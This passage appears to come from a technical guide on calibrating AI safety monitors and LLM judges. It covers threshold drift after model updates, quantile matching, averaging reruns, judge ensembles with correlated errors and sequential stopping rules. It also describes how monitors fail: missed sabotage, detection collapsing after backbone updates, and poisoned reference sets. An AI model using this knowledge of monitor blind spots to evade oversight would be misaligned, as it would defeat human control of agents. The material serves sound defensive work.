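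Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how such changes affect a fixed threshold. They studied activation monitors that flag harmful prompts with a small classifier called a probe. They set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate, then replaced the language model with an updated one without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

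In the worst case, an update to Mistral-7B raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 because the update raised scores for harmful and harmless prompts together. The only update that lowered the false positive rate, also to Mistral, was more dangerous because reviewers would have seen only fewer alerts. Detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

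A check based on AUROC would have missed nearly all of this. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) had proposed such criteria, and none of the 18 probes needed attention under them. Shire and Kim also ran 156 tests at different depths inside the models, in which a rule based on AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases where the false positive rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts now crossed the threshold caught 93.6% of those cases and correctly passed 88.6% of the cases without such a change.

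### Refitting the threshold

A team can detect and correct these shifts by rescoring a fixed set of reference trajectories whenever the model, prompt, sampling settings or scoring software changes. Since the trajectories stay the same, any lasting change in their scores must come from the monitor.

A small set of trajectories is enough to detect a large shift. In Sunkavalli's audit, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have revealed four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point shift, required about 100 essays. For a monitor with run noise of 0.8 points, running each version once would usually reveal a uniform shift of 0.7 points with 20 trajectories, or 0.3 points with 100. The reference set should include cases near the threshold, chosen by their average score over several runs. Cases chosen because they scored 7 once will score lower next time,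 and the monitor will appear to have become more lenient.

A threshold can stop working as intended even if the average score stays the same. In Sunkavalli's audit, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved no model's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000, but it removed much of the run noise. With less noise, fewer scores are extreme. In the example with harmless trajectories that average 4, a threshold set to flag 1% of them would flag only about 0.3% if the noise disappeared.

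The team repairs the threshold by matching quantiles. If the old monitor's threshold of 7 flagged 1% of the harmless reference trajectories, the new monitor's threshold is the score that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored harmless prompts in their first nine tests, and each time the average false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Berlin extends the idea to the whole scale. After each update, a fitted curve converts the new model's raw scores to a standard scale, so other software can keep its thresholds. On that scale, 0.5 always means a false positive rate of 0.1% and 0.7 always means 0.01%.

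Matching many quantiles takes a lot of data. Sunkavalli used 100 essays to translate the models' scores into human ones. The typical error was 191 points with no correction, 160 after subtracting the average offset, 154 with a straight-line fit, and 178 with full quantile matching, which overfit the small sample. A team with a hundred reference trajectories should therefore correct only the average shift, and one with many thousands can match the quantile it needs.

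Matching restores the false positive rate but not necessarily detection. After the worst Mistral update, the reset threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before it. Matching also doesn't make individual verdicts agree. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of the essays in Sunkavalli's audit. Correcting its average score cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%. The reference set should therefore also contain known bad trajectories, so the team can see which ones the new monitor misses.

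Live traffic is a risky substitute for the stored set. Shire and Kim also matched quantiles on unlabelled prompts. This worked when 1% of the prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the method raised the threshold, and detection fell to between 20% and 32%.

Even a stored set needs protection from contamination. To simulate an attack, Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, and the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. A few mislabelled trajectories at the top of a reference set would have the same effect.

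The stored set also becomes less representative as agents get new tools and longer tasks, so the team should regularly score a fresh sample of traffic alongside it. If the alert rate rises while the reference scores stay the same, the monitor hasn't changed. Either the agents' ordinary work now looks more suspicious and the threshold needs refitting, or the agents are misbehaving more often. The team can't tell which from the scores, so someone has to read the new alerts before raising the threshold.

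## What repeated sampling and averaging can and cannot fix

When a monitor gives a case a 7 on one run and a 6 on the next, running it several times and averaging the scores gives a steadier score. Averaging does not remove the offsets caused by the model, the wording and the order.

### The error of an average

A monitor's score on run $j$ is what the trajectory merits, plus an offset $o$, plus that run's noise $e_j$. The offset is the same on every run, so the error of an average over $k$ runs is

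$$\bar{x}_k-\text{merit}=o+\frac{e_1+\dots+e_k}{k}.$$

If the noise is independent between runs and has a standard deviation of $s$, its average has a variance of $s^2/k$. Over many trajectories, the mean squared error is then

$$\tau^2+\frac{s^2}{k},$$

where $\tau$ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the offset.

If the offset is typically 1.0 point and the run noise is 0.8, one run has a typical error of $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.8^2}=1.28$ points. Averaging two runs lowers this to 1.15, five runs to 1.06 and twenty to 1.02, but no number of runs lowers it below the 1.0-point offset.

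Averaging helps much more when the offset is small. With an offset of 0.3 and the same noise, five runs cut the typical error from 0.85 to 0.47. A team can't tell from reruns whether its offset is large or small, so it needs reference scores from people or from a better grading process to estimate it.

Averaging does nothing if the runs aren't independent. If responses are cached, repeated calls return the same score, and at temperature 0 there may be little noise to remove.

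### Steadier verdicts on borderline cases

Averaging $k$ runs divides the noise by $\sqrt{k}$, so averaging five runs reduces it from 0.8 points to 0.36. With a threshold of 7, this lowers the chance of escalating a case that averages 6.5 from 27% to 8%, and raises it from 73% to 92% for a case that averages 7.5. In both cases the flip rate falls from 39% to 15%.

Whether the steadier verdict is right depends on the offset. The deployment-script case merited 6.0, but the model's tendency to score harshly and the rubric's wording raised its average to 7.2. If scores aren't rounded, averaging more runs increases the chance of wrongly escalating this case from 60% with one run to 71% with five and 89% with 25.

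### Why averages need their own threshold

Averaging makes extreme scores rarer, so a threshold fitted to single runs is too strict for averages. Suppose harmless trajectories average 4 and bad ones 8, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points within each group and run noise of 0.8. The table shows the threshold that flags 1% of harmless trajectories and the share of bad ones it catches.

| Runs averaged | Threshold for 1% false positives | Bad trajectories caught |
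|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.36 | 67% |
| 2 | 7.09 | 75% |
| 5 | 6.91 | 81% |
| Unlimited | 6.79 | 84% |

A team that switched to five runs but kept the threshold at 7.36 would flag only 0.4% of harmless trajectories and catch 70% of the bad ones. It would run the monitor five times as often to detect three percentage points more of the bad trajectories, while refitting the threshold would have raised detection by fourteen points. The second run alone provides almost half of the possible gain.

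Rounding is another reason to refit the escalation threshold when averaging scores. If the threshold is 7, an assessment of 6.5 meets it on a single run because the score rounds up, but the average of many runs must reach 7.0. A case with a typical assessment of 6.8 would be escalated on about 65% of single runs but almost never on the average of a hundred.

Averaging lets the team set a finer threshold. Five whole-number scores give an average in steps of 0.2, so the threshold can fall between 7 and 8. Apollo Research mentions this as a benefit of averaging severity scores.

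To fit the new threshold, the team has to score every harmless trajectory in its sample five times. For measuring an overall rate, such as the share of bad trajectories caught, extra trajectories usually help more than extra runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. They calculate that unlimited repetition can reduce the variance of a model's average score by at most a factor of

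$$1+\frac{\text{variance between runs}}{\text{variance between problems}}.$$

The median factor was 1.34, which would narrow a confidence interval by only 14%. It was so low because about 80% of problems gave the same result on all five runs.

Repeating runs is worthwhile when new test cases are expensive. In Zhou and colleagues' cost model, the best number of runs per case is the square root of the product of the variance ratio and the cost of a new case relative to a run. If labelling a trajectory cost 100 times as much as a monitor call, and the variance ratio were 0.34, the best number would be about six. The 0.34 figure comes from coding tests at a temperature of 0.3, so a monitoring team should measure its own ratio, which two or three runs per trajectory are enough to estimate roughly.

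### Mean, median, majority vote and maximum

A team can also combine runs by taking the median score, a majority vote on the verdicts, or the highest score. With an odd number of runs, the median and the majority vote always give the same verdict. For example, the median of five scores reaches the escalation threshold if and only if at least three of the scores do. The table shows the chance of escalation at a threshold of 7, for normally distributed run noise of 0.8 points.

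| Case's average score | One run | Mean of five | Median or majority of five | Highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 11% | 0.3% | 1% | 43% |
| 6.5 | 27% | 8% | 12% | 79% |
| 7.5 | 73% | 92% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 89% | 99.7% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Taking the mean or median of repeated scores reduces both misses and false alarms, as judged against the monitor's typical score. Taking the maximum nearly eliminates misses but produces many more false alarms, which is a serious problem when most traffic is harmless.

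Part of that difference disappears if the team refits the threshold for each rule. Taking the highest of five scores raises the typical score by about 0.9 points, and a higher threshold can compensate. The rules still differ in noise after refitting. For this kind of noise, the mean is the least noisy of the three for the same number of calls. The median of five runs is about as noisy as a mean of three or four, and the maximum of five is about as noisy as a mean of two.

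Noise in a real monitor may look quite different. Suppose the only evidence of sabotage is one line in a long transcript, and the monitor detects it in 20% of runs, scoring 9 when it does and 3 when it doesn't. With five runs and a threshold of 7, the maximum score catches the sabotage 67% of the time. The majority vote catches it 6% of the time and the mean less than 1%, because the runs that miss the line usually outnumber those that detect it.

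Taking the highest score also preserves mistakes. If the monitor misreads harmless transcripts on 1% of runs, independently each time, taking the highest of five scores raises the false positive rate to 4.9%, while a majority vote reduces it to almost zero. The highest score therefore suits monitors that tend to overlook things, particularly if they quote their evidence so that a reviewer can quickly dismiss a misreading. If most errors come from over-interpreting ordinary work, a mean or a majority vote is safer.

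With an even number of votes, the team also needs a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can affect measured accuracy. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), judges compared two answers four times, using two wordings and both orders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of Qwen3.6-27B's votes that split 2–2 from 19% to 39%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points if ties counted as no decision and rose by 8.0 if they were broken at random. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them was statistically clear. For a monitor, choosing whether to escalate on two votes out of four or require three means setting a threshold, which the team should fit like any other.

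### How many votes a verdict needs

Yagubyan used the 50 repeated comparisons per question to estimate how often a majority vote over fewer runs would reproduce the 50-run verdict. For the two small chatbot judges, a single run did so 86.6% of the time on average. Three runs reached 90%, and eleven reached 95%.

These averages mostly reflect the easy questions. On questions where fewer than 10% of verdicts differed from the majority, one vote reached 90% and three reached 95%. On the other 15 questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 didn't reach 95%. The paper's abstract gives 15 votes as the number needed for 95% on unstable questions, but in its detailed results 15 votes reach only 90%.

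Close cases need many runs before the majority verdict is stable. The invented monitor in the deployment-script case escalates on 61% of runs. A majority vote over eleven runs gives the more common verdict only 78% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 53 runs. If the monitor escalated on 55% of runs, reaching 95% would take about 270. A team that wants every verdict to be stable will use most of its runs on cases where the monitor's verdicts split almost evenly. Sending those cases to a person after a few runs makes more sense.

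### Repeatable and still biased

Yagubyan's target was the judge's own majority verdict, so the curve measures repeatability, not accuracy. Even with 50 votes each, the two judges' verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions. On three of those, one verdict was a tie and the other was not.

Prompt wording still mattered after repeated voting. Yagubyan rewrote the judging prompt and ran each version 20 times on each of ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of those majorities were probably close enough to change by chance, but 20 votes don't guarantee that two reasonable prompts will agree.

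Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit measured how much repeated runs could reduce disagreement between judges. On the 1000-point scale, differences in the judges' overall severity had a variance of 4,048. Their disagreements about particular essays and essay topics added 3,716, and run noise added 1,877. These figures imply that a single run of one judge typically differs by 98 points from the score the whole panel would converge on. Averaging three runs lowers this difference to 92 points, and averaging unlimited runs would lower it to 88.

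Eleven of the panel's twelve judges were stricter than the human graders, and an average over all twelve would still be about 88 points below the human scores. Adding judges removes only the part of this offset that varies from judge to judge.

Sunkavalli concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Nine of the twelve judges met a common standard of self-consistency with one run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge came no closer to a human grader than a second human did. The human scores on the Brazilian essays came from practice platforms and contain errors, so the 88-point gap may partly reflect lenient graders, but rerunning the judges can't close it.

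### Averaging different models

Averaging different models can reduce offsets, if the models don't share them. With $m$ equally good judges, one run each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two judges' offsets, the mean squared error is

$$\tau^2\,\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}+\frac{s^2}{m}.$$

In the earlier example, with an offset of 1.0 and noise of 0.8, averaging three judges with independent offsets gives a typical error of 0.74 points. If their offsets correlate at 0.7, the error is 1.01. Averaging three runs of one judge gives 1.10, so using three different judges is better even when they are fairly similar.

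In Apollo Research's comparison of 16 monitors of coding agents, averaging scores from different models consistently beat averaging reruns of one model, most clearly on mean absolute error. Reruns helped small models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, but the largest ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained little. Even for small models, adding a call to a different model almost always helped more than a second call to the same one. Two cheap models together often beat one run of an expensive model.

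The choice of models mattered because some made similar mistakes. Apollo subtracted each monitor's score from the reference score and correlated these differences across monitors. The correlations reached 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed more closely with each other on how to rank the trajectories (0.93) than any model did with the reference (at most 0.90). Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

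| Best choice by mean absolute error | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 |

Every winning pair and trio combined monitors from different providers, but the gains are modest. The best trio cut the error by 9%, whereas three equally good monitors with independent errors would have cut it by about 42%. Apollo picked these ensembles from 120 possible pairs and 560 possible trios after seeing the results, and warns that the figures are an upper bound. The reference scores came from several language models working together, which may also favour an average of several models.

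Cost may decide which monitors many teams use. Apollo's recommended trio of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.89 per trajectory, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8 alone and $0.044 for Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 Nano. For 100,000 trajectories, the totals are $89,000, $42,000 and $4,400.

An ensemble's average scores are also comparable only when the same monitors run each time. If three monitors score a case 5, 7 and 7, the average is 6.3. If the first is unavailable, the average rises to 7, which can put the case over the threshold even though nothing about the case has changed. The team therefore needs a separate threshold for each combination of monitors it is prepared to use.

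### How many independent votes a panel has

The formula for correlated offsets leads to a simple measure of how much a panel's size exaggerates its evidence. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average error of $m$ judges varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.7 count as 1.25. As the panel grows, the number approaches $1/\rho$, or 1.4 in this case.

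In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges provided 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

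The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, while its best single member was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a team would need labelled data to identify that judge.

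Kohli also tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Asking the judges to reason first increased the correlation to 0.46. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

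The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges picked the better of two chatbot answers. The table gives results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of such judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
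| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, yet they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The mixed panel had almost three times as many effective votes as these models but was less accurate, so the number of effective votes is a poor basis for choosing a panel. On a second dataset, about safety, the three frontier models averaged 71% accuracy individually, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate. The mixed panel did best on that dataset, with 71.3%.

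Kohli and Hossain et al. both counted right and wrong verdicts instead of errors in graded scores, and neither paper tested monitors of agents. Apollo's correlations suggest that monitors have the same problem, at least within the Claude and GPT families. Correlations also don't measure any offset that all the monitors share. If every monitor in a panel scored internal work two points too low, their errors could look independent even though their average was two points too low.

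### Averaging over reworded prompts

A team that has only one suitable model can vary the wording instead. Each call has its own noise, so averaging one run of each of five wordings reduces noise as much as averaging five runs of one wording, and it also reduces some of the offset due to wording. Suppose the 1.0-point offset combines 0.5 points from wording with 0.87 points from other sources, as $1.0^2=0.5^2+0.87^2$. Five runs of one wording then have a typical error of 1.06 points, compared with 0.96 for one run of each of five independent wordings. The wordings need to be about equally good, because averaging a careful rubric with four vague ones would probably give a worse score than the careful rubric alone.

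Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLMs that judge text in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using an original prompt and four rewordings. The table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores on the three datasets that had them.

| Dataset | Original wording | Most common score of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
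| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The average did best on all three datasets, and taking the most common score did worse than the original wording on two. Subasic and colleagues prefer a third rule, which accepts a score only if more than half of the wordings agree on it. This rule reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.63, but apparently by leaving out answers without such agreement, which were 41% of answers on graded scales. A monitor can't leave these out, because it has to score every trajectory. When they used the average for those answers, the correlation was higher than with averaging alone on one dataset and lower on the other two.

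They didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so part of the gain may come from judging more than once. The judges ran at almost zero temperature, though, so repeating one wording would have added little. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) offers weaker evidence for the same idea. A small change to the prompt moved about 30% of individual judges' scores by one point, while the combined score of a jury of models hardly changed.

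Varying the wording matters more at low temperature. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B under 48 wordings and found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate between identical reruns from 35% to 0.6%. But the average amount that changing the wording added to the flip rate rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points. Suppose one wording produces answer A 60% of the time and another produces answer B 60% of the time. At temperature 0, the first always produces A and the second always produces B, so rerunning either one won't reveal that the answer depends on the wording.

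Rewording the prompt may help less than adding a different model. Subasic and colleagues found that votes from one model under different prompt wordings agreed more than votes from different models, and took this as a sign that varying the prompt gives more reliable results, but votes can also agree because they share a mistake. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, measured errors directly. Its 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A new prompt for an existing model therefore added less than a model from a new family. Correlated judges can still be worth combining, since this panel beat each of its members, unlike most of Kohli's panels.

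### Rerunning only near the threshold

Most trajectories score so far from the threshold that more runs wouldn't change the verdict. A team can therefore score everything once and rerun only the borderline cases.

If harmless trajectories score 4 on average and their scores vary as before, about 8% will score between 6 and 8 on the first run. Running only that 8% four more times brings the total to 132,000 calls for 100,000 trajectories, instead of the 500,000 needed to run every trajectory five times. At Apollo's price for Opus 4.8, this costs about $55,000 instead of $210,000.

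The rerun zone has to extend to both sides of the threshold, because rerunning cases on only one side unintentionally moves the threshold. If a team tries to spare reviewers by rerunning only the escalated cases and dropping those that score below 7 the second time, a case that averages 7.5 has to score at least 7 twice, and its chance of reaching a reviewer falls from 73% to 54%. Rerunning only the cases that first score below 7 raises the chance for a case that averages 6.5 from 27% to 46%.

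Even with a balanced zone, selection biases the first score. When harmless trajectories score 7 on the first run, noise has raised that score by an average of 0.9 points. Including it in an average of five raises the result by almost 0.2 points. The team could discard the first score, but that wastes a call. A better solution is to run the harmless reference trajectories through the whole procedure, including reruns, and fit the final threshold to the results.

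The team should also decide beforehand when to stop sampling. If an engineer reruns a case that averages 6.5 until it scores a 7, that will happen within ten runs 95% of the time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) traces formal stopping rules to the statistician Abraham Wald's work on quality control. Some rules end sampling when the estimate is precise enough, and others when the evidence favours one conclusion strongly enough.

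Suppose a monitor's scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the team wants to tell cases that average 7.5 from cases that average 6.5, with at most about a 5% chance of error either way. Under Wald's method, each score $x$ changes the log-likelihood ratio by $(x-7)/0.64$, and sampling stops when the total passes $\pm\ln 19$, or about ±2.94. Equivalently, the team can add up each score's difference from 7 and stop when the sum reaches about +1.9 or −1.9.

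With whole-number scores, a first score of 5 or less closes the case, and a first score of 9 or 10 escalates it. If the deployment-script case scored 7, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 8, the running total would be 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the monitor would escalate the case after six runs. A case that averages 7.5 needs four or five runs on average, while a rule with a fixed number of runs would need seven. A case that averages exactly 7 can take much longer, so the rule needs a limit, perhaps ten runs, after which a person reviews the case.

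Bayesian statisticians would object that the reason for stopping doesn't matter, because their conclusions depend only on the data and the prior assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* relies on this principle, but warns that the stopping decision can be invalid if items are chosen adaptively or the model changes during the test. The statistical model also has to be right. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated two judges rating 100 chatbot answers by drawing each score from the judge's token probabilities. The aim was to count the answers that a judge would give a 5 out of 5 on more than 75% of runs, which resembles counting the cases a monitor would reliably escalate.

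An adaptive method that concentrated calls on the uncertain answers was as accurate as spreading calls evenly, with 81% to 88% fewer calls. Its 90% intervals contained the true count in 98% to 100% of simulations. When the model of the scores fit poorly, they contained it in only 13% to 23%, because the method kept sampling the answers that the model described badly. A team that uses such a method should check it against a sample of cases that have each been run many times.

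A program can also try to predict which cases need more calls. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to skip the extra wordings when the first verdict would probably match the consensus. They report that this cut the average from five calls to about two and gave the same decision as the full procedure in 86% of cases. But the two-call figure is calculated as if every case were stable. The average is closer to three when calculated with the paper's own estimates of how many cases are unstable on graded scales.

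*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) chooses judges by a rule set in advance. It adds judges to a panel until no remaining candidate improves the results by at least a set amount, drops those that duplicate others, and sends specialists only the cases they are good at. In monitoring, a judge that specializes in exposed credentials might read only sessions that involve passwords or keys.

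For borderline cases, Apollo's results suggest using the extra calls on a model from another provider instead of rerunning the first. But rerunning only the scores near the threshold will miss cases that the first monitor confidently gets wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the production-pipeline case a 2 instead of an 8, so a policy of rerunning scores from 6 to 8 would miss it. To find such cases, a different monitor or a person also has to review a random sample of the low-scoring ones.
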